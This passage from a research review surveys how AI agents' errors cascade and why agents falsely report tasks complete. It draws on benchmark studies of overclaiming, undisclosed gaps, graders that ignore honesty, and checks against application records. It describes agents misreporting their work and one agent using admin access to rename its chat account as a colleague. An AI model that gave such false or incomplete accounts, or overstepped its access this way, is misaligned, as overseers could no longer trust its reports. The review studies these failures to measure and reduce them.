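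Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the roughly 1,120 runs that contained a mistake, which Rahman and colleagues count as recovery. In 38.5% of those runs, the agent never acknowledged the mistake in its later reasoning. When agents did notice a mistake, it was usually because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

Rahman and colleagues describe a "failure signature" in which the agent doesn't recover from a mistake, doesn't notice it and carries on. All three happened together in only 13.7% of these runs. Based on the percentages, agents noticed the mistake and still failed in at least about 31% of the runs.

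Results varied widely by type of work. In the software repairs, agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved 72% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to tests and error traces catching what the agents had missed. On the command-line tasks, agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks.

Within each of these two domains, the recovery rates of agents that noticed the mistake and agents that didn't differed by at most two percentage points. Noticing may still help, because the two groups had made different mistakes, and those that trigger an error message may be harder to repair. In the previous section's desktop restarts, which compared agents on the same states, a notice about the error led to more recoveries.

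### Why one wrong step follows another

In the software repairs, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. On the command-line tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues interpret this increase as errors cascading through the run.

Errors would also cluster if some tasks were simply much harder than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8% of all steps belong to hard tasks, where the agent gets half its steps wrong, and 92% belong to easy tasks, where it gets 1% wrong. No mistake affects any other. The chance of a wrong step right after a wrong step is then

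(0.08 × 0.5² + 0.92 × 0.01²) / (0.08 × 0.5 + 0.92 × 0.01) ≈ 0.408

After a correct step, the chance is about 0.031. These figures almost exactly match those for the software repairs, even though no error in the example comes from an earlier one. A wrong step is only a sign that the agent is probably working on a hard task.

Comparing runs of the same model on the same task removes this problem. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, did this using the tool calls that successful runs of a task had in common. After a call outside this shared path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, more than double the usual rate. Differences between tasks can't explain this increase, but a single detour often takes several calls, so two off-path calls in a row may be one mistake counted twice. The increase is also much smaller than the more than tenfold jump in the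 pooled data. The two studies measure different things, but the contrast is consistent with task difficulty accounting for a good part of that jump.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises the same concern about programs that predict whether a run will fail. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, these programs can barely predict early in a run which attempts at the same task will fail, and their apparent success comes mostly from comparing runs of different tasks.

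Rahman and colleagues provide more direct evidence of inheritance. They had a language model read the coding and command-line runs and judge whether each of 6,967 mistakes was new or a consequence of an earlier one. New mistakes fell from 58% of the total in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Across whole runs, about 55% of mistakes were consequences of earlier ones, an estimate based on the rates for each type of mistake. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, while reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first ones. The causes are one model's judgments, and a second model's judgments agreed with them only moderately (a kappa of 0.64).

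Inherited errors seem much rarer in some other kinds of work. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, examined agents that search the web and write reports, and mapped their errors as a directed acyclic graph. Depending on the system, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions built on an earlier false claim. These are percentages of all planned actions, most of which were sound, while the 55% above is a percentage of mistakes, so the figures aren't comparable. A research agent can also consult a new source at each step, which makes it less dependent on its earlier results.

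### Failures with no wrong step

The annotators found no wrong step in 588 of the failed runs, about 43%. Rahman and colleagues suggest that these failures built up from several weak decisions. Other explanations also fit the definition. An agent can fail by leaving something out, so there may be no step that contains the error. A decision can be reasonable given what the agent knew and still turn out badly. An agent can also run out of steps while doing sensible work.

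The study reports that 84.1% of failed coding and command-line runs ended on a step that looked correct. That figure includes failed runs in which every step was labelled correct, and without them it is about 72%. The labels also ignore what the software returned and whether the agent said it had failed. A run that ended with the agent saying it couldn't finish might therefore count as a silent failure, so 84.1% is not the share of failed runs that appeared to have succeeded.

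A run can also solve its task and do damage elsewhere. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, most of them irreversible, such as overwriting files or deleting data. The annotators had labelled 54% of these steps correct, because the labels measure progress on the task. Such labels could also miss a wrong change to a record that the task didn't mention.

### How long an error stays hidden

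In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished when an error occurs from when it becomes visible. They analysed 1,794 command-line runs, 1,184 of which had failed, from seven 2025 models in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked each failed run. The annotators marked three points: the error that decided the outcome, the "lock-in" after which they saw no successful correction, and the first visible sign of trouble.

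The median failed run had 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16. Within a run, agents had a median of only one step to recover between the decisive error and lock-in, and 39% of decisive errors left no gap. The difference between the two medians, about five steps, therefore overstates how long agents typically had to recover.

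In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, it ran a command to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. Zhao and colleagues judged that the mistake became locked in at step 6, but the first error message didn't appear until step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository.

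Even then, the agent could presumably have moved the finished pages. Lock-in describes what the agents did, and Zhao and colleagues say they don't know whether recovery was impossible. Every failed run that contains a decisive error must have a lock-in point, so finding it early is weaker evidence than it seems.

In 57.9% of the failed runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unchecked assumption. A lack of knowledge or skill accounted for 32.8%. The wrong customer type in the SaaS-Bench run would be hard to classify, because Claude Opus 4.6 made an unchecked assumption about a distinction it apparently didn't know.

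Errors were common in successful runs too. Zhao and colleagues found at least one in 71% of them, while Rahman and colleagues, who studied command-line tasks, found one in only 23% of solved runs. Both teams took many of their runs from the same public collection, so the difference probably comes more from what they counted as an error than from the agents. Because of this overlap, the two studies also don't independently confirm each other.

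### Contradicting evidence that agents didn't use

Wang and colleagues studied what happened between the error and the failure in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a corpus of 184 failures that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). The agents in Who&When answer questions that require web searches, files or calculations. In 126 of the 184 runs, a program assembled a team for each question using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs four specialised agents.

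A separate instance of the language model Claude annotated the runs, reading each in full and filling in a 38-field record. No human annotators repeated the work. The step it chose as the error's origin matched the step that people had marked in Who&When in 40 of 88 runs, was earlier in 37, and was later in 11.

The median error began 18% of the way through the run. Errors then passed through a median of five recorded hops, each a reuse of the wrong information, before the failure became visible. Wrong decisions started 42% of the failures, and invented facts or values started 26%. In some of these cases, an agent passed a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool, and the tool reported success.

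In 68 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure appeared. An agent acted on it in only seven of those runs. The evidence went unused in 60 (88%). In 41 of these, an agent received the evidence but no agent mentioned it, and in the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and continued as before. For example, one agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

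That percentage would be lower in a sample that included successful runs, because agents that use such evidence often go on to succeed. Zhao and colleagues found visible error signals in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successes and, before lock-in, in only 37% of the failures. Some signals may have pointed to easier problems, so we can't attribute the whole difference to attentiveness. An annotator who knows that a run failed will also spot contradictions more easily than an agent in the middle of it.

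Agents responded to the error in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but relied on the same false assumption, so the problem returned.

For each run, the annotating model also judged which controls could have seen the error and reached the information it affected:

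| Control | What it does | Most direct control (runs) | Could have reached the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Reads evidence the agent didn't use | 11 | 74% |
| Task contract | Fixes the goal, limits and acceptance criteria before work starts | 17 | 67% |
| Environment check | Compares a belief with the actual state before the agent acts on it | 17 | 43% |
| Stall rule | Stops or escalates a run that is making no progress | 14 | 40% |
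| Provenance | Stores each fact with its source | 20 | 38% |
| Human review | Lets a person reject or escalate an action | 0 | 33% |
| Runtime policy | Blocks actions that break set rules | 3 | 32% |
| Tests | Compare the result with a stated requirement | 8 | 21% |
| Coordination protocol | Controls how agents hand work to each other | 4 | 19% |
| Information-flow separation | Keeps untrusted data from directing actions | 1 | 4% |
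| Checkpoint and restore | Returns the agent to a saved state | 0 | 1% |

Wang and colleagues did not test any of these controls. The independent judge ranks first largely because contradicting evidence was present in 72% of runs, so its 74% is nearly the same finding. A judge may also miss evidence it receives, as the models that Rahman and colleagues tested did in most of the long runs they read.

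Wang and colleagues also estimate that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs, but a checkpoint can't detect an error, so something else would have to trigger the restoration. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and a restored agent would probably have repeated it.

The environment check is the closest match for a wrong customer record. But its 43% is a poor guide to how well it would work there, because the agents in this sample mostly answered questions and seldom created records they could reread.

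### When the harness produces the answer

Wang and colleagues also found a problem in Who&When by searching the text of all 184 runs, without using the annotating model. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%), the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of these runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed the orchestrator in four of the 25 and another agent, mostly the web browser agent, in the other 21.

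Those labels aren't necessarily wrong, since a browsing agent may have made a mistake long before the crash. But correcting that mistake would not have saved the run if the filter had still rejected the orchestrator's request. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes more generally that the cause sometimes lies outside the agent, because a broken dependency or a faulty test can make a correct action look defective. It recommends repeating the same work with a different agent, harness or environment to see whether the failure recurs, and leaving the cause undetermined if the evidence doesn't settle it.

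A crash of this kind makes earlier mistakes look more damaging than they were, because the final answer is wrong whether or not those mistakes reached it.

### Rival definitions of the root error

Suppose that an agent has to bill a client company. At step 2 it creates a bill instead of an invoice, and at step 3 it deletes the bill. At step 5 it writes in its plan that the customer is a person. It saves a customer record of that type at step 8 and emails the invoice, which it can't recall, at step 14. The definitions in use would place the root of this failure at different steps:

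| Source | Step it looks for | Step in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | The first wrong step, even if the agent later repairs it | 2 |
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | The earliest mistake whose correction would turn failure into success | 5, or 2 if read literally |
| Wang and colleagues | The earliest fault whose consequences reach the failure | 5 |

Three more definitions widen the range of steps that could count as the error. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the mistake whose consequences best explain the outcome, which would probably be step 8. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, which could be as late as step 14. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the earliest step that introduces a decisive error and remains unrepaired at the end, which would be step 5. This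 last definition is closest to the meaning of "root error" used here.

Who&When also states its definition formally. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step *t* corrected and every later action adjusted to be right. The mistake is decisive if *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0, and the root is the decisive mistake with the smallest *t*. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive in any failed run of a solvable task, even if the agent would have repaired that mistake anyway.

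Bi and colleagues criticise the Who&When labels on these grounds, saying that the labels tend to mark early slips that capable agents can fix. Wang and colleagues placed the origin later than the human label in 11 runs, which gives this criticism some support. In most of those runs, the agents had repaired the labelled error and a different one caused the failure.

In Who&When, three experts judged what would have happened in the corrected runs, but nobody carried those runs out. The experts spent about 84 hours in total and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

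Even a careful definition leaves a lot of room for judgement. In *LongRCA Bench*, which contains 1,140 failed runs, two annotators working separately chose the same step in only 40.3% of the pairs compared, and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. The annotators in *Failure as a Process* agreed far more closely, but the runs were much shorter and the annotators had started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have drawn them to the same answer.

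Whether errors begin early also depends on the data. For command-line tasks, errors began at a median of step 7 both in *Failure as a Process* and in the benchmark that Rahman and colleagues built from their runs. But in that benchmark's software repairs, the median first mistake came at step 14, and the median failed run had only 23 steps. In *LongRCA Bench*, the median run had 145 steps and the median root error came with 48 steps remaining, so a typical root error occurred about two-thirds of the way through. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* found that decisive steps came early in hand-built systems but were scattered across the run in automatically assembled teams.

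A late root error can still spread far. In one *LongRCA Bench* run, a team of agents was planning a trip when, at step 73, one agent recorded nightly hotel prices as the total for two nights. The figure was a valid number, so nothing flagged it. Later planning and checking steps kept it, and when the team corrected an arithmetic error in the budget for food and activities, it left the hotel total unchanged.

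### Evidence from deployment

All of these runs come from benchmarks, and most involve code or questions rather than business records. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, no action touched a shared or outside system.

They separately describe a run closer to office work, in a simulated software company. An agent built on Amazon Nova Pro had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its account "Alex Turner", so the directory listed two people with that name. It then wrote to a different colleague, Mike Chen, addressing him as Alex. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for Alex to reply.

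Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the decision to alter the directory. But the record doesn't show that the renaming led the agent to write to the wrong person, so these may be two separate mistakes. The renamed account also stayed in the shared system after the run ended, where it could have misled other people or programs. Restoring the agent's memory would not have reversed the renaming.

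Data from working systems mostly describe how firms use agents. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before an intervention and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Errors have fewer steps to spread unnoticed in such systems. In the SaaS-Bench run, the agent opened the balance report 52 steps after saving the wrong customer. A person checking every ten steps would have had several chances to catch the mistake if they had opened the customer record.

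The clinic pilot described earlier covered real runs but didn't check whether the orders were right. None of these sources documents a wrong record passing between a firm's live applications or estimates how often that happens. Such cases wouldn't show up in ordinary error logs, so a firm would have to compare a sample of finished records with the original requests and trace each wrong one back to the step that created it.

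## Why agents report completion when the work is wrong

A firm that can't inspect every record may rely on the agent's final report to know whether a task succeeded. But agents often report that a task is done when the records show that it isn't. In benchmarks, the share of failed runs that end with such a false report ranges from 3% to 90%, partly because agents and tasks differ and partly because studies count different things.

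### Three kinds of misleading report

An agent's completion report can be misleading for several reasons. The agent may have a mistaken belief, as when it attaches two invoices to the wrong customer record and then reports that it has billed the client. It may claim work it never did, such as checking the client's balance when it never opened the balance report. Or it may leave out work it skipped. If it issues only one of the two invoices and describes only that one, everything in the report is true, but the reader isn't told that the other invoice wasn't issued.

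An error inherited from an earlier step directly explains a false report only when the agent believes what it reports. A wrong customer record can lead an agent to misstate who owes the money, but it gives the agent no reason to say it checked something it didn't, or to leave out the fact that an invoice is missing.

A reviewer can catch some of these errors from the trajectory, which shows whether the agent opened the balance report. But if the agent used the wrong customer record, the trajectory may support every line of its completion report, so the reviewer would have to look at the record itself.

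### How often failed runs end in a claim of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The agent uses tools to change bookings, orders or accounts, and a program then compares the final state with the required one. The runs used eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and 1,730 failed.

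Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" marked a false success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human marked an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous.

| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 of 1,797 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
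| Retail | 895 of 4,029 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 of 4,050 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

A manual check of 200 failed runs agreed with the labels in 91.5% of cases. But the wording rules don't check whether each statement is true. If an agent correctly reports a refund but has changed the wrong flight, the run counts as a false success because it failed and the message sounded confident.

In the telecom domain, the simulated customer can also check the state, so the agent isn't the only one who can tell whether a fix worked. Advani offers only as a hypothesis that this suppresses false reports, because there was just one such domain and it produced only 15 false successes. Telecom agents may also have transferred more customers to a human, which counts as an honest failure.

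The model matters as well. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

Advani also studied AppWorld, where some agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a verdict, 1,425 (75.8%) had recorded "success". Advani excluded two agent designs that always wrote "success" when they finished, which lowers the percentage, and 3,120 runs that ended without a verdict, which raises it. The models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, are old.

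Agents that failed were more likely to falsely record success on easy tasks (88.2% of failures at the lowest difficulty level) than on hard ones (70.1% at the highest). On the easy tasks, agents that falsely recorded success had made an average of 23 calls to the applications, compared with 37 for those that recorded failure. Many of the agents that falsely recorded success may have stopped before finding out what the task involved.

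### What a completion claim is worth

A user usually doesn't know which runs have failed, so the share of completion claims that are true is a more useful figure. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) measured it in *CURA* for a system built on qwen3.7-plus that attempted 361 desktop tasks. The system fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71. Of the failures, 64 ended with a claim of success, six ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped one. The agent never used its action for declaring failure in about 9,100 model calls.

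The agent claimed completion 331 times and was right 267 times, or 80.7%. It solved 80.3% of all its tasks, so a user who ignored the reports and assumed success every time would have been right almost as often. The agent claimed completion in 92% of its successes and 90% of its failures.

A much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, was right in only 44.9% of its completion claims on the same tasks. But it solved just 32.1% of them, so its claims carried more information. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the odds of success after and before seeing a claim shows how much more likely the agent was to make one when it had succeeded:

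(0.449 / 0.551) / (0.321 / 0.679) ≈ 1.7

The same ratio is 1.02 for the stronger agent. Completion claims can therefore become more accurate just because an agent gets better at the work, even if its reports become less informative.

In the stronger system, a separate stage looked for evidence that a task was impossible before the main agent started. This stage refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. The lack of failure reports therefore applies to the main agent, which did the work. These figures come from a single system with 71 failures.

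### False confirmation from the software

In some runs, the software gives the agent false information. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, altered 519 tasks on seven websites. In one type of alteration, the site returned a forged message that a change had succeeded, but the server's data stayed the same. The agent could discover this by reading the record again.

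Six agents that received a text version of each page faced forged messages in 504 runs and failed in 70% of those runs. When asked to return an item bought from an online shop, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted the return, received the forged response and declared the run finished at step 5 without checking the order. It completed the same task on the unaltered site.

The same agents failed about 44% of the time across all 519 tasks on the unaltered sites, so the forged messages didn't cause all of the failures. In every run of the similar airline test described earlier, GPT-5.6 Luna noticed in time that the reservation hadn't changed, so some newer models may be much better at checking.

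Across all types of alteration, 54% to 85% of the runs that these agents declared finished had failed, depending on the agent. Yin and colleagues call such a failure a "belief failure" if the agent ended its run with a required change missing, and these made up 75% of the agents' total failures. But an agent that ends a run hasn't necessarily claimed success, and it may have stopped for a reason other than believing the work was complete.

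### Reports of work the agent didn't do

*OverclaimBench* tests what agents report about their own actions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files, such as mathematical proofs or a billing service's code, and to explain how they had scoped the review. The tasks were feasible, and every collection fitted within each model's context limit. A program checked which files had appeared in the agent's tool results. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

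Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. Another model compared the final reports with the measured coverage:

| Report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Didn't disclose the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Together, false claims and undisclosed gaps account for 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. The mix varied a lot by model. In its incomplete reviews, Claude Opus 5 claimed full coverage 59% of the time but never left a gap undisclosed. In its own, Grok-4.6 made a false claim only 10% of the time but left the gap undisclosed 66% of the time. A test that counted only false claims would have made Grok-4.6 look far more honest than it was.

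The false reports also hid mistakes in the work. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (77%), but they told the user that the review was incomplete.

These rates come from tasks that Smyth and colleagues designed to be demanding, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also depend heavily on the denominator, as a comparison of three of the studies shows:

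| Study | Misleading reports | Share of failed or incomplete runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, customer service | 616 | 36% | 6% |
| Kumar and colleagues, desktop tasks | 64 | 90% | 18% |
| Smyth and colleagues, file reviews | 622 | 80% | 55% |

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports that coding agents had written for software developers on real projects. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%) and three or more in 57. The accuracy figures they publish for a detector imply that about a fifth of the individual claims were false or unsupported.

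This rate includes much more than false claims of completion. A report with one unsupported explanation of a bug counts, even if the agent finished the work. The developers chose to publish their sessions, so the sample may not represent private company projects.

Yang and colleagues studied the types of false claim in a separate set of 339 claims, which agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Many of these reports described work the agent had really done. One agent merged some code, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the code to the wrong repository. As with the wrong customer record, each action succeeded but the result was in the wrong place.

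### A wrong date that the agent noticed

An agent can also report a mistake as fixed after noticing it. This happened in the expense reimbursement described earlier (SaaS-Bench task bof_023), where the agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had to enter a bill dated 20 March 2026 in the accounting program BigCapital and then record its payment.

At step 124, the agent opened the saved bill and saw that the date was 19 March. It noted the error, wrote in its memory that it needed to change the date, and clicked "Edit Bill".

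By step 165, the agent had recorded the payment. The screen showed the bill as paid, and the agent judged the step a success. Its memory now listed the bill as created and paid, without the date. It also marked "Create bill" as complete in its to-do file.

The agent ended the run at step 210 and reported in its summary that the bill was dated 20 March. The date in the database was still 19 March. The payment and balance had passed their checks, so the wrong date hadn't spread to them.

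According to Shi and colleagues, the agent never checked whether its correction had taken effect. It may have mistakenly believed that the edit had worked, but no later observation supported that belief, and the last date it is known to have seen was the wrong one. This makes the misleading report hard to classify, and several of the explanations that researchers have suggested for false reports could apply to it.

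### Confirmation of something else

The word "Paid" was good evidence that the payment had gone through, but it didn't show whether the date was right. The agent still took it as confirmation of the whole job, as happened with the correct balance in the Arcturus Digital run.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in 56 of the 339 claims they studied (16.5%), where the agent treated a real edit or a limited check as proof of a broader result. In one case, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program and told the user the plugin should now start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. Another agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had covered the previous version.

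Misleading confirmation has the best experimental support of the explanations considered here, because Yin and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without it. One group of their changes to the software mainly tested whether agents checked the result of an action, for instance by showing a false "Saved" message or silently failing to save. These changes lowered the agents' success rates by 25 to 39 percentage points. The experiment does not show how often agents misread an accurate screen.

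### Summaries that follow the plan

The date in the final summary of bof_023 matches the instructions and the agent's plan, but not the database. The agent could have written its summary from its to-do file, which now listed the planned tasks as complete.

A case in Yang and colleagues' collection fits this explanation. An agent adding explanatory pop-ups to a web page reported "7 locations updated". At one of the seven, it had added the supporting code but not the pop-up, so its count included a change it had intended but not finished.

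This explanation is untested. An experimenter could test it by pausing a run before the final report, removing the plan and to-do list from the context, and checking whether the summary becomes more accurate. A second experiment could test a different remedy by requiring the agent to reread each record before writing its summary. The new observations might correct the report even if the plan stayed in the context.

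### Doubts that don't reach the report

More reasoning doesn't necessarily make an agent's report more accurate. Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview had the highest rate of false success in Advani's customer-service data. Its reasoning in those runs averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for other models. Advani found that the model tended to argue that the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

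This comparison uses different models, so it doesn't show that reasoning caused the false reports. A fair test would run the same model on the same tasks with reasoning on and off.

In Kumar and colleagues' failed runs, the agent's reasoning often contained doubts that it didn't report. In one run, the agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then marked it as done. In another, it wrote that it had been going in circles, then also marked the task as done. Phrases suggesting a change of approach or a lack of progress appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. However, failed runs were 2.4 times as long, which gave the agent more chances to use such phrases, and an agent may also write "not working" about a problem it later solves.

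Still, in 61 of the 64 false completion claims, the agent acknowledged no obstacle. In some of these cases, it may have mistakenly believed that it had overcome the problem. That explanation is less convincing when the agent has just concluded that the task can't be done. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception, though they didn't design the study to test for it.

In other failures, the agent showed no sign of doubt. In one document-editing task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan assumed the wrong formatting and would have scored only 0.29. When the researchers supplied content that met the grader's requirements, the same agent scored 0.99. This kind of false report most resembles an inherited error, because the agent worked accurately from a wrong starting point.

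### Lost evidence

The agent in bof_023 wrote its summary 86 steps after it saw the wrong date. Its memory no longer mentioned the problem by step 165, so it may have had no reminder to check the date. Shortening an agent's history could cause false reports by removing such evidence.

But agents also make false reports when they have little history to lose. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a simulated house, where the tasks were to find objects, move them or turn them on. Each task had a limit of 5 to 40 steps, and agents kept up to 20 turns of history. Each run ended with a report, which the researchers scored separately from the state of the house.

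For the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had neither moved closer to its target nor changed any relevant object. Losing an early observation probably doesn't explain most of these reports. The agents may have misjudged what they saw or reported success as a default way to end the run.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether more information would help. They told agents when an object was too far away to use or when something had blocked their path, but not whether they had completed the task. False reports became more common for four of the ten models and less common for the other six, though for one of those six the drop was only 0.1 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4, false reports fell by 23 points, but the share of runs that ended in a correct report of a completed task rose by less than one point. Most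 of the drop came from runs that now failed in other ways, such as running out of steps without reporting anything.

Agents can also finish a task without reporting it. InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 of 1,000 episodes, but in 201 of those it ran out of steps without reporting completion, often because it kept moving around the house. Doing a task and recognising that it is done therefore seem to be partly separate abilities. These experiments used a simulated house, so the rates may not carry over to office software.

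### Rewards that ignore honesty

Training could also encourage false reports. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Whether this favours honest reports depends on what the grader checks.

Suppose an agent thinks its work has a probability *q* of being right. If the grader awards 1 point for correct work that the agent reports as done and 0 for everything else, reporting completion earns *q* points on average and admitting failure earns nothing. The agent does best by claiming completion even when *q* is tiny. If an honest admission earned *h* points and a false claim cost *c*, claiming completion would be better only when

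*q* > (*h* + *c*) / (1 + *c*)

With *h* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.5, the agent should claim completion only if it estimates that its work has more than about a 47% chance of being right.

Some graders don't check the agent's report. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a training task that an AI coding agent had built. The model being trained had to deliver audio clips by an approved route and report the delivery status accurately. In two attempts, it tried to deliver the clips before it had permission, and the tool rejected the request. It apologised for the error in one attempt, but in the other it stated that it had delivered the clips. In both, it later obtained permission and delivered them correctly. Both attempts earned full reward because the grader checked the final delivery but not the conversation.

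This example shows that a grader can fail to reward honesty, but it doesn't show that the grader taught the model to make false claims. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the ones with higher rewards. The recorded attempts in this environment all received full reward, so none was reinforced over the others. Training would reinforce false claims only if attempts containing them tended to score higher, for example because the grader accepted the claims in the report as true.

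Some evidence suggests that graders of that kind cause problems. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by o3, a model released in 2025, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues report that in Qwen-AgentWorld, a project that trained a model to predict the output of software tools, the model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. This raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. The model only simulated tools, but an agent whose grader trusts its report would have a similar incentive.

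OpenAI tried to fix the problem in o3 by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 205 of their 219 incomplete reviews in *OverclaimBench*. This doesn't show that the remedy failed, because Smyth and colleagues had no version of GPT-5.6 trained without it for comparison, and their tasks were long but possible. They suggest that training may reward the appearance of completion, but they didn't test whether this causes false reports.

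A test would require training two copies of a model on the same tasks and changing only how the grader treats the report. The grader would also have to penalise undisclosed gaps, or the model could avoid false claims by leaving things out. Yang and colleagues propose comparing an accurate report, an exaggerated one and an overcautious one, all describing the same work. The work should get the same score in all three cases, and the accurate report should score highest.

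### When another agent relies on the report

A false report can become an early error if another agent builds on it. For example, an agent may split a job among subagents and combine their reports. If one subagent falsely reports that it read every file, the main agent can believe the claim and repeat it.

Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews in which they either required or forbade six models to use subagents. Subagents increased the share of reviews that covered every file. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the final report was misleading 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The reviews that remained incomplete may have been unusually difficult, so this doesn't prove that using subagents makes an agent less honest. The published rates also don't separate main agents that repeated a subagent's false claim from those that made one up.

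AI developers have begun to track these problems. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic scores the Claude 5 models on false completion claims in its system cards, which describe how its models behaved in testing. Anthropic acknowledges in the card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

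False reports can also pass from one session to the next. In one of the cases Yang and colleagues collected, a coding agent reported that a project's list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14. It had added 4, so the total was 10. The user questioned the total, and the agent corrected it in the project's status file. If the user hadn't asked, an agent that later relied on the file would have started with the wrong total.

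## Checking results against the applications' own records

An agent, or the harness around it, can check a result before later steps use it. The best evidence is in the applications' own records, because they show what the software stored, which may differ from what the agent meant to store. But a check can catch an error only if it covers the part of the result that is wrong. In the SaaS-Bench run with the wrong customer record (task bof_032), the agent checked the amount owed, but the error was in the customer's identity.

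### What each check catches

In a read-back, the agent queries a record after writing it and compares the stored values with what it intended. This catches values that didn't save or that the program changed. In the expense reimbursement, reopening the bill would have shown that its date was still 19 March. Shi and colleagues recommend rereading fields after submission and querying records after creation, but they didn't test whether this improves scores.

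A read-back checks only the fields it reads. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. A database trigger, a rule that makes the database carry out a further change automatically, also creates a notification that nobody approved. Rereading the invoice confirms that it is marked as paid but does not reveal the notification.

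An identity check tests whether a record has the right type and key, the value that people and other records use to find it. If the agent had searched for a company customer named exactly "Arcturus Digital", as the benchmark's script later did, it would have found none. A looser search might have returned the record for Elena Vasquez.

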